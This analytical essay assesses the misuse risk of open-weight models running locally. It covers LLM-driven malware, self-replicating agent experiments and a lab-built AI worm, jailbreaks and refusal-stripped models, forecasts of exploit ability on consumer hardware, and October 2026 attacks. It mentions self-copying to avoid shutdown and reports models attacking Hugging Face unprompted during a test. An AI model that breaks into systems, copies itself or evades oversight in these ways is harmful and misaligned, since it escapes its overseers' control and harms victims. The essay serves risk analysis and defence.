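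Hosted use has also been getting cheaper fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on several benchmarks fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. They attribute a factor of about 3 to more efficient models and software, which home users can benefit from too. The rest came from cheaper hardware and competition between hosts, but hardware prices have lately risen for home buyers.

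The trend could reverse. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that computing will become more expensive as models do more valuable work. Patel writes that an H100 that could replace a software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. In that case, people who already owned a capable machine would have an advantage over people who had to rent.

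### Who can see the work, and who can stop it

| | Closed model through an account | Open-weight model from a hosting company | Open-weight model on a rented server | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the requests | The developer or its partner | The hosting company | Normally only the customer | Only the user |
| Who can cut off access | The developer or its partner | The hosting company, but others may offer the same model | The rental company | Nobody |
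| Payment record | For use of the model | For use of the model | For a server | For a computer |
| Works offline | No | No | No | Yes |

A rented server is nearly as private as a home computer. The rental company usually knows only that a customer is keeping its processors busy, though it can shut the server down if someone complains. The model's refusals offer the same protection on both. About a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, jyn linked to a version from which a group called DeAlignAI had removed the refusals, and anyone can load that version on either machine.

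Running a model at home removes more supervision when the alternative is a hosted model, because the companies that host models sometimes catch attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, malicious software for Android phones that sent a description of the screen to Google's Gemini model and received instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the assets behind it. The same report describes a hacking group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. If the group had used a model on its own machines, Google would probably not have seen any of these prompts. Supervision therefore gives defenders information about attackers' methods even when it doesn't stop the attackers.

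There is also evidence that supervision stops few people. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco Talos, draws on prompt logs that attackers had exposed by mistake. Most of the attackers got what they wanted without sophisticated tricks, often by just saying they had permission. One was building a tool to knock websites offline and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions. The model began to object strongly only after it had written the basic program. After a refusal, another attacker switched to an uncensored model and finished the task.

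Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers used mostly closed models. The sample over-represents closed models, because the popular coding tools built around them leave logs on the user's machine. It also over-represents careless attackers, and is weak evidence about people who gave up after a refusal or lost their accounts early. Still, criminals who get this much help from the best models have little reason to use a weaker one at home. That would change if developers of closed models became much stricter.

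Payment records are a weak obstacle too. Axios reports that some attackers seemed to be using compromised company accounts, so the bill went to the victim, in the victim's name. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a trade in anonymous access to premium models, using software that registers accounts automatically and switches to new ones when the free trials run out.

Working offline hardly helps a hacker, who needs a connection to reach the target. It could matter more to someone planning a biological attack. If they used a local model and a local collection of papers, no company would have a record of their prompts or searches, which may be the only early signs of a plan that one person carries out alone.

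Running models at home increases the number of places where a model can run without supervision. A government could ask a few dozen hosting and rental companies to check their customers, but it has no comparable way to supervise millions of private computers. Home use would not give far more people access to capable models, because a hosted model needs only a phone and an account, so more people can already use one than own a machine with 128 GB of memory.

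### Malicious software that uses a language model

Ordinary malware follows instructions that its author wrote in advance. Security programs can learn to recognise its code, and the author often has to send new commands from a server that defenders can find and block. A language model could write fresh code on each infected computer and choose the next step without contacting the author.

So far, known malware that uses a language model mostly calls a hosted one. In June 2025, Google identified a Russian state hacking group using PROMPTSTEAL (also known as LAMEHUG), which was disguised as an image generator while it queried a model for commands to run on the victim's computer. According to Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, it used Qwen 2.5-Coder 32B through Hugging Face. That model takes up only 16 GB at 4 bits, but the group probably used a hosted copy because many office computers couldn't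 run it and the download might attract attention.

When malware relies on a hosted model, defenders have a way to intervene, and some malware writers have tried to get around this. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before each action and can continue if one of them is unavailable. Neely (2026) points out in *When command and control moves into model APIs* that its requests may still leave traces with the providers, whose refusals and account controls can interrupt it. The public sample has dummy credentials, and nobody has confirmed an attack with it. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes another program that can switch models after a refusal or skip the AI step.

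Software that runs its model locally avoids the providers altogether. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* reports that in August 2025 the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used an open-weight OpenAI model to write its scripts. It appeared to be a proof of concept and not part of a real campaign, according to Notebookcheck's *ESET uncovers PromptLock ransomware prototype powered by local LLMs*. It closely resembles the academic prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which also had open-weight models write all of its malicious code during the attack. To run PromptLock, Splunk set up a virtual machine with 16 GB of memory and eight processor cores, which it considered more than a standard computer has (*PromptLock PoC Ransomware*).

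An attacker can avoid that problem if the victim's computer already has a model. Import AI (2025) describes a prototype from the security company Dreadnode that uses the small model Microsoft includes with some Windows computers. ThreatCluster reports that QuietVault, a program that steals passwords and access keys, used AI command-line tools it found on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. As the models that come with ordinary computers improve, this kind of software gets better without its author doing anything.

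The alternative is to make the model small enough to include in the malicious software. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters on two simple tasks: listing a computer's files and writing a program that keeps access open. The largest model succeeded at least 99 percent of the time when given five tries and a description of the method to follow.

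That result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that receives the method only has to turn it into code, which the attacker could have done in advance. The attacker gains code that differs each time, which makes it harder for antivirus software to recognise. Even at 4 bits, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 750 MB, far more than most malicious programs. Hortea and colleagues conclude that models of this size still demand too much computing for widespread use in malware, though they expect this obstacle to shrink.

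### AI agents that copy themselves

Running a model on somebody else's computer is harder when the model has to break into that computer by itself. Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade tested whether an agent could break into a server, copy its own weights and software there, and start the copy. Qwen3.6 27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse, or 33 percent. GPT-5.4 also managed 33 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 81 percent, but they copied the weights of another Qwen model because they have no access to their own. In one demonstration, the 27B model started with a single prompt and spread through three more servers, on three continents in all, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

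The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The prompt also gave the agent the target's address. On the open internet, the agent would first have to find a machine that was both vulnerable and able to hold the model, which Air and colleagues consider the main obstacle.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a second team (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) built a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. They ran it 15 times in a sealed network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. On average, it gained full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor.

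Only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor. Copies of the worm on the others sent their questions to infected machines that could run the model. A worm of this design can therefore spread to computers far too small for its model, as long as it finds a large enough one now and then. (In the main trials, a shared pool of processors stood in for the infected ones. Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the worm could install the model on a new machine, and it succeeded in 69 percent of attempts.)

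Guan and colleagues argue that small models reason well enough to attack but lack technical details, so the worm's software gave the model those details when they became relevant. Using public documents about three flaws that became known after the model was trained, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It often failed because the model wrote faulty code, but other copies of the worm tried the same machine again. As in the Palisade experiment, every target had a flaw and none had active defences.

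A model that needs 16 GB of memory instead of 80 GB can run on many more machines, which makes it easier for copies to spread. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. As a rough calculation, a copy that made one attempt an hour for that long would make 240 attempts. With a 33 percent success rate against suitable machines, the number of copies would grow if more than about 1 in 80 of the machines they tried were suitable. A suitable machine here is one that is as poorly defended as the test servers and has enough memory for the model. Real targets are rarely that easy, and large file transfers and a busy graphics card might lead to a copy being detected much sooner.

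If such a worm relied on a hosted model, the provider could disable every copy by closing one account. Copies that run their own model have no such weak point, so defenders would have to find and remove them one by one.

All of this assumes that a person starts the process. Some researchers worry that an agent might copy itself unprompted to avoid being shut down. Air and colleagues report that the UK institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but that models told to copy themselves succeeded 60 percent of the time in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2023. A closed frontier model would have to steal its own weights and find hardware that could run them, whereas a small open-weight model can download its weights, as some agents in the Palisade experiment did.

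Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites one outside expert who said that self-copying is probably less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and ordinary hacking. Neither team tested self-copying on consumer hardware. Air and colleagues argue that their smaller models would fit on an RTX 5090, which is true at 4 bits, but they ran them on an A100. Nobody has yet shown that a 4-bit copy on a gaming card could break into another machine and install itself there.

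## When will today's most dangerous abilities fit on a laptop?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model known to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish. Less than five months later, a downloadable model could do nearly the same, and at least part of the ability now fits on a desktop with 256 GB of memory. Based on parameter counts, the ability is projected to fit on a 32 GB gaming card in November 2027, or in early 2029 if progress is half as fast.

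Biology has no comparable starting date. Models have steadily improved on written biology tests, but so far they have had little measured effect on what novices achieve in a laboratory.

### The steps so far

| Step | First model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 |
| Open-weight model of any size | GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 |
| 256 GB machine | GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits, on thin evidence | Late August 2026 |
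| 128 GB laptop | GLM-5.3 Flash at 2 bits fits, but nobody has tested it | – |
| 24–32 GB graphics card | None known | – |
| 16 GB machine | None known | – |

GLM-5.3 is in the table because of its near tie with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and a test described in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). An Anthropic researcher left the model working for a day on a copy of a popular browser and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files from the visitor's computer.

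The evidence for GLM-5.3 Flash is a single reported attack on Chrome, with no success rate. The model also came out before the 256 GB Mac Studio, for which jyn gives a release date of 22 September.

Models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card can find software flaws but don't yet seem able to combine them. Veiseh (2026), who runs the security company MindFort, used one local graphics card to test a version of Qwen3.8 27B that doesn't refuse requests. It found 45 confirmed vulnerabilities at about $1.14 each, but most were minor, and Veiseh considers the model unsuited to advanced exploit chains. The security firm SRLabs had the similar-sized Qwen3.6 35B-A3B review code on a Mac laptop, and its findings almost matched those of cloud models when the software around it was good enough. Both tests come from companies in the security business, and neither shows a small model building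 a complete exploit.

The ability to attack whole networks is separate and will reach laptops later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model was the first open-weight one to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. Neither model completed the hardest network.

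### Projecting the next step

Under the densing law, the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card holds about 40 billion at 4 bits, so

halvings = log2(753 ÷ 40) = 4.2

4.2 × 3.5 months = 15 months

Counted from late August 2026, that gives November 2027.

The table repeats the calculation for other machines and two slower rates. The first assumes that parameters halve every seven months, which is half the speed used above. The second, slower still, is based on an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. If developers split that saving equally between fewer parameters and less training text, parameters fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year and halve every 9.3 months.

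| Machine | Parameters at 4 bits | Halving every 3.5 months | Every 7 months | Every 9.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB laptop | 160 billion | April 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 |
| 32 GB card | 40 billion | November 2027 | February 2029 | December 2029 |
| 16 GB laptop | 14 billion | May 2028 | January 2030 | February 2031 |

The date depends far more on the rate than on the details of memory. The figure of 40 billion parameters allows for only 8,000 tokens of context, which is too little for building exploits. Allowing for 110,000 tokens, with the key-value cache at 8 bits, would leave space for about 29 billion parameters and delay the date by less than two months at the fastest rate.

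The size of the starting model matters more. If GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, turns out to be as good at exploits as the full model, the parameter count needs to halve only three times to fit that ability on a 32 GB card, and the date moves up to July 2027. Network attack ability would take longer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and if K3.1 Pro is the same size, its ability would fit on the same card around August 2028 at the fastest rate.

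*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) reports that the densing law comes from 51 base models (models before post-training) tested on exam questions, reasoning, mathematics and short programs. None of those tests involves hacking. For general ability, though, progress has been at least as fast as the law predicts. The next table uses Epoch AI's capability scores to show how long it took a model of at most 40 billion parameters to match each of three much larger open-weight models.

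| Large model | Small model that caught up | Projected time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Phi-4, December 2024 | 12 months | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Magistral Small, June 2025 | 14 months | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, February 2026 | 14 months | 13 months |

If Epoch AI's list is missing some small models, the actual times could only be shorter than the measured ones. However, the scores are uncertain by several points, and Magistral Small had an advantage over DeepSeek-V3 because only Magistral Small reasoned at length before answering.

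### Published forecasts and their record

Most forecasts of when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview gave dates that were too late. In April, Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects, put the usual delay between a closed model and an open-weight match at 6 to 18 months. Lambert also guessed, with heavy caveats, that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 H100 processors, costing about $10,000 a day. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploits with less than a tenth of that number of parameters. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) accepts that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold.

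In July, the blogger solresol made a forecast by adding up typical delays: 4 to 8 months from closed to open-weight models, 10 to 20 more to a consumer graphics card, and another 12 to an office computer. The forecast put open-weight models capable of cyber warfare between April and August 2027, and Mythos-class models on a consumer card in 2028 or 2029. The open-weight date was 8 to 12 months too late because solresol treated Mythos as a specialised system that OpenAI and Google would need until the end of 2026 to match, although AISI had seen a similar jump in GPT-5.5 that spring. The delay of 4 to 8 months proved right when counted from April. Adding solresol's next delay of 10 to 20 months to GLM-5.3's release date puts Mythos-class models on a consumer card between June 2027 and April 2028.

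A simpler method came closer. Citizen Hacker, a site that tracks how long open-weight models take to match closed ones on a software engineering test, found that the delay had shrunk from 440 days to 106. Counting 106 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview gives 22 July, about five weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

Ahmad Osman, whose company helps people run models on their own hardware, uses the densing law to forecast that a model of GLM-5.2's class will run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. He calls this forecast conservative. By August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B had almost fulfilled it on the Intelligence Index of the time, but not on the newer version, which has more long tasks. Whether a forecast about a "class" of ability comes true can therefore depend on the test used.

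Osman also recalls predicting in December that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on a single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB, and says this came true by March. Epoch AI's scores suggest it took longer. No open-weight model of any size on its list matched Opus 4.5 until GLM-5.1 in April. The July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored well above Opus 4.5 when uncompressed, and it should fit on the card if compressed to about 2 bits per weight.

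Saagar Pateder expects a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 to fit in 16 GB by early 2029. Epoch AI's index allows a rough check of that date. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on it in June 2026, and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0 in April. Frontier models have been gaining 14 points a year. At that pace, home models would reach Fable 5's score in July 2027. At 10 points a year, which is closer to their own recent pace, they would reach it in January 2028. Shrinking the model from 35 to 14 billion parameters would take another 5 to 9 months, so Pateder's date looks slightly late for general ability.

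### Why one skill can jump

All these projections assume that exploit building spreads at about the same pace as general ability, and it may not. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's skill a "step-change". They were most worried that it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete one.

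Because errors compound over long tasks, even a smooth improvement in the underlying skill can produce such a jump. On an exploit with five necessary steps, a model that completes each step 40 percent of the time succeeds in about 1 percent of attempts, and one that completes each step 60 percent of the time succeeds in about 8 percent. A benchmark that averages separate questions would show the same progress as a steady rise.

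Anthropic's second test fits this pattern. Models had to take full control of open-source programs in 100 tasks. Vonk reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 percent of them and GLM-5.3 in 4 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero. These numbers are small, and a model with a true success rate of 1 percent would score zero in 100 tasks more than a third of the time. Still, a model that runs on a home computer and scores only slightly below GLM-5.3 on a general index might build almost no working exploits.

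A model with a lower general score can also be better at a dangerous task. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.1 scores four points below Claude Opus 4.6, a gap equal to more than three months of frontier progress. But the blog Dual Use found that GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws in ten private scenarios.

Training explains much of this. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks and released its weights about ten weeks after those of GLM-5.2, which has the same number of parameters. Interconnects argued in April that open-weight models could stay close to the frontier in this field because so much code is public. When the ability will fit on a 32 GB card therefore depends heavily on whether someone gives a small model the same kind of training. It could arrive well before November 2027 if a developer does so soon, or much later if small models prove too unreliable over many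 steps.

### What could change the pace

The limit on how many facts a small model can store probably slows exploit development only slightly, because an attacker can supply the code and manuals. It would matter more for abilities that need broad expertise. Larger models keep an advantage in knowledge even where small ones have caught up in programming. In Osman's comparison, Qwen3.6 27B beat a 397-billion-parameter predecessor on some coding tests but trailed it on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

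High memory prices affect how many people can run a model more than they affect the date when it will fit on a laptop. In *The Hardware Stood Still*, ailocal predicted that laptops would stay at 128 GB at least until the end of 2026, and Apple's October models matched this prediction. But doubling a laptop's memory brings that date forward only as much as halving the memory a given ability needs, which takes three and a half months at the fastest rate.

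Closed developers can withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 nearly matched it within five months. Hiding a model's reasoning does not slow the later steps, because GLM-5.3 can be the teacher for those. The last steps would be harder if the few companies that publish strong small models stopped doing so, since hobbyists can fine-tune a model but can seldom afford to train one from scratch.

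Low-bit training could bring the dates forward. Osman mentions that Nvidia has already trained a large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in a 4-bit format. If the scaling law from Maskey and colleagues holds for large models, training for 1.25 bits per weight instead of 4.25 would raise the effective size of the largest model on a 32 GB card by about half. The dates would then come two months earlier at the fastest rate, or four months earlier at half that rate, but developers could make this gain only once.

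Better software around the model could shorten the wait further. solresol cites an estimate by the forecasting site Metaculus that good tools and instructions were worth about nine months of model progress in a forecasting tournament. The figure may not carry over to hacking, but SRLabs' results with a laptop also suggest that such software helps. It includes retrieval, which can supply details of a newly published flaw that no model has in its weights.

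AI-run research is the hardest factor to estimate because it would change the rate of progress. AI agents can already compress models far better than a standard method can. If they also helped developers cut the halving time from 3.5 months to 2.5, the date for the 32 GB card would move up from November 2027 to July 2027.

On 5 November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a more capable closed model, and restricted who can use it. It solved 48.5 percent of ExploitGym, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*. GLM-5.3 solved 15 percent in Z.ai's tests, though the conditions may have differed. If the usual lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027. jyn expects that by September 2027 a GLM model will reach the level of GPT-6 Astra, which has a perfect score on ExploitBench.

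## Have freely downloadable models caused more harm so far?

Nobody has publicly shown that open-weight models have made serious attacks much more common. When investigators have named the AI model used in an attack, it has usually been a closed one. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions of April 2026, but it is weak evidence about whether harm has increased moderately, because an attack planned on a private computer rarely leaves a trace of which model the attacker used.

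### Harm compared with what?

An attacker who used an open-weight model might have succeeded just as well with a closed model, a search engine or ordinary hacking tools. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose attackers use a new open-weight model in 100 successful break-ins in a year, 70 of which would have succeeded anyway with other tools. If defenders use the same model to prevent 20 other break-ins, the release has caused a net increase of 10. If they prevented more than 30, the release would have reduced the total number of break-ins.

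The second term is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the world without the release. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. The security company Aisle also claimed that its AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests.

The harm from downloadable models should also be compared with what closed models already allow, and the evidence on how well closed models' safeguards work is conflicting. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. But the attackers in Cisco Talos' logs, who mostly used closed models, met little resistance. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that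 get around a model's refusals on almost any subject, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People may also get into restricted models without permission. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems, according to The Week's *AI arms race*. Publishing similar weights adds little risk if closed models are as easy to misuse as they appear in the Talos logs, but if they are as well protected as Claude was in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 gave criminals something they could hardly get elsewhere.

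The result also depends on which other models are assumed to be available. Without GLM-5.3, attackers could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro about ten weeks later, so GLM-5.3 by itself may only have made some attacks happen sooner. The added harm would be larger if the comparison were a world with no strong open-weight models. When each release is compared only with a world missing that one model, every release can look harmless while total harm keeps rising, as Wallace and colleagues warned when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

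### What people predicted in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model would let attackers exploit flaws unknown to the developer (zero-days) in essentially all software, and that "it would be chaos". On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, later cited these statements as examples of the language he was arguing against, though he considers Mowshowitz's more reasonable than the others.

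Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, made the narrower forecast that attackers would probably exploit more known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months, raising the risk of large-scale disruption and data breaches. This prediction is the easiest to check because it has a rough time frame and describes what attackers would do. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that month against "fearmongering" about open weights, but granted that the danger to computer systems was far more tangible than earlier worries about GPT-4 and biology.

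### Black October

GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, software that teams use to store and manage code, one day after the flaw was disclosed. October had so many critical flaws that people online began calling it Black October. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight incidents from about a week.

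The most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. They let an attacker take over the computer that runs a site. Security teams at Calif and Google's subsidiary Wiz found them using the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. Silcock argues that language models are very good at this step, turning a vague description of a problem into a working exploit.

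The flaws were easy to find once people knew where to look. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard, who heard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. His team found the same problem that night, using a frontier model he doesn't name and a prompt that amounted to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Amazon reported attacks starting on 17 October. Chainguard shipped corrected versions about six hours before the official fix on 21 October.

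*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China used the PHP2Shell flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. Some critics think the alarm was exaggerated. Silcock links to an argument that language models produce "exploits" that work only under unrealistic assumptions, such as a server that already runs code the attacker has uploaded. The reported attacks make that argument hard to accept for PHP2Shell.

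| Event | AI model shown to be involved | Open-weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the PHP flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon | No |
| Break-ins through the PHP flaws | None identified | Not shown |
| September attacks on GitLab | None identified | Not shown |
| October attempt on Alpine Linux's GitLab server | None identified | Not shown |
| Suspected theft of billions in cryptocurrency from Binance | None identified | Not shown |
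| Chinese group's attack on cloud accounts | Open-source agent software, model not named | Not shown |
| Criminal attacks that combined several models | Claude and open-weight models | Yes |

The attempt on Alpine Linux, an operating system project, apparently failed, but the project rebuilt its server. It also found that updating GitLab had not fixed the flaw, which was in a separate component, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

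The last two rows come from Azhar (2026), *The internet's Wuhan moment*. Microsoft said the Chinese group's agents made 2,900 login attempts a minute across more than 2,250 organisations and gained control of cloud accounts in under three hours. The agents were open-source, but open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the group could have used either kind of model. In the final case, reported by Wired, the attackers used Claude for the thinking and cheaper models for the repetitive work. They did use an open-weight model, but it may mainly have lowered their costs. Azhar's answer to whether open models are to blame is "Not right now".

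Closed models discovered the PHP flaws, but attackers may have used other models to exploit them. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an exploit, so some of the attackers may well have used it once the corrected code was public. Those who attacked on 17 October had no published fix to work from, so they must have found the flaw themselves, heard about it from someone, or started from the old audit.

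Much of the disruption came from precautions. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that thirty-two UK government services went offline, mostly so that staff could install the fix and not because of confirmed break-ins. The forum 4chan made itself read-only. The Internet Archive was attacked, and it was briefly offline while its staff worked through the night. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, which Lambert takes as a sign that the system is working. Even so, the strain could slow the response to the next attack. Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare, expects a couple of years in which every week feels as if "the sky is falling". As far as anyone has shown, closed models caused most of October's extra work.

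### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

On 6 October, before the worst of this, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected a clear increase in security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump. He wrote that people who warned against open weights had in effect made a testable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

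GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months after Mythos Preview, which weakens this argument. Fasano and colleagues report that, in the meantime, selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An attacker with the same model in April would have faced software without any of the resulting repairs. A quiet September is therefore equally consistent with the defenders' head start having worked. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, let alone for victims to discover and report attacks.

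Lambert revisited the argument on 30 October. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and he conceded that "fine" undersells the situation for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described the change soberly. He now distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder, which is how he sees October, and public infrastructure failing. He uses the Firefox exploit to explain why flaws don't translate directly into harm. The attacker still has to take several more steps, including getting victims to visit a prepared website.

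Some of Lambert's critics replied that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. Wiblin's statement comes very close to such a prediction, although it was about criminals having Mythos in April, which never happened. Mowshowitz compares October with the year 2000 computer problem, which did little damage because people had worked to prevent it. On that view, low damage doesn't prove that the danger was small. But the comparison applies equally to flaws that closed models find, so it supports taking AI-assisted hacking seriously more than it supports opposing open weights in particular.

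*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that criminals will use open-weight models and may do billions of dollars in damage, but it does not count this among the risks that people must prevent in advance. It argues that criminal hacking is visible from the start, so society can respond as it grows, whereas a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready. This reasoning applies much less well to an engineered virus than to harms people can notice and repair.

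Anthropic's position is about capability. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3, with so few safeguards against misuse, makes attackers considerably more capable. Measurements by the UK's AISI support this, since they imply that hacking skills first seen in supervised closed models become available without supervision four to seven months later. Both claims can be true even if Lambert is right about the harm so far, because attackers may be slow to use the capabilities they have. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, notes that AI tools for deceiving people had been widely available for a few years without completely changing how attackers operate.

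### Why private misuse is hard to see

Anthropic could discover and report a large espionage campaign that used Claude because the attackers' requests passed through its service. When the model runs on the attacker's own machine, investigators have only evidence from the victim's side, such as network traffic, stolen passwords and malicious code, which normally doesn't identify a model.

Public cases therefore overstate how often attackers use closed models. Suppose attackers carry out 200 AI-assisted break-ins, half with closed models and half with open-weight models on their own machines. If 10 percent of the first group become public but only 1 percent of the second, there will be ten public cases involving closed models and one involving an open-weight model. The true rates are unknown.

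The same problem affects biology. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions the September revelation that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. A similar conversation with a model running on a laptop would probably never become public.

Counting all attacks, whatever the tool, avoids this bias but makes small effects hard to detect. If the number of serious break-ins already varies by 20 percent from month to month, nobody would notice an extra 5 percent caused by a release, especially while closed models are also pushing the number up. A tenfold increase would be obvious. So the absence of a visible catastrophe is good evidence that GLM-5.3 did not cause one within two months, but very weak evidence that it caused no smaller harm. It is equally weak evidence that a lot of hidden harm is taking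 place.

Better records would help. For every case, incident responders could note whether they found signs of AI use, which model they suspect and how confidently, and how long after a flaw's disclosure the attack began. Companies that host open-weight models could publish how many customers they cut off for hacking, which would at least give a minimum. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) suggests that Congress could require incident reports, but the proposal responds to AI companies' own testing failures. Records of criminal attacks would have to come from victims and the firms they hire.

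Staggered releases are another source of evidence. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service about two weeks before publishing its weights in November. If the kinds of attacks the model is good at increased only after the weights came out, and attacks beyond its ability did not increase, that would suggest that publishing the weights made a difference. Two weeks is a short interval for this comparison, though, because criminals don't switch tools immediately.

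It would also help if people recorded their predictions in advance. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, 15 October), Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack with AI. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen. These can be tested only once an attack has occurred, so they can't be used to measure how much harm open-weight models are doing in the meantime.

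### What defenders have gained

The best-known defensive use of an open-weight model was against an attack by OpenAI's closed models. In June, those models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to Azhar, nobody had told them to attack the site, and they were looking for information that might help them pass. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack.

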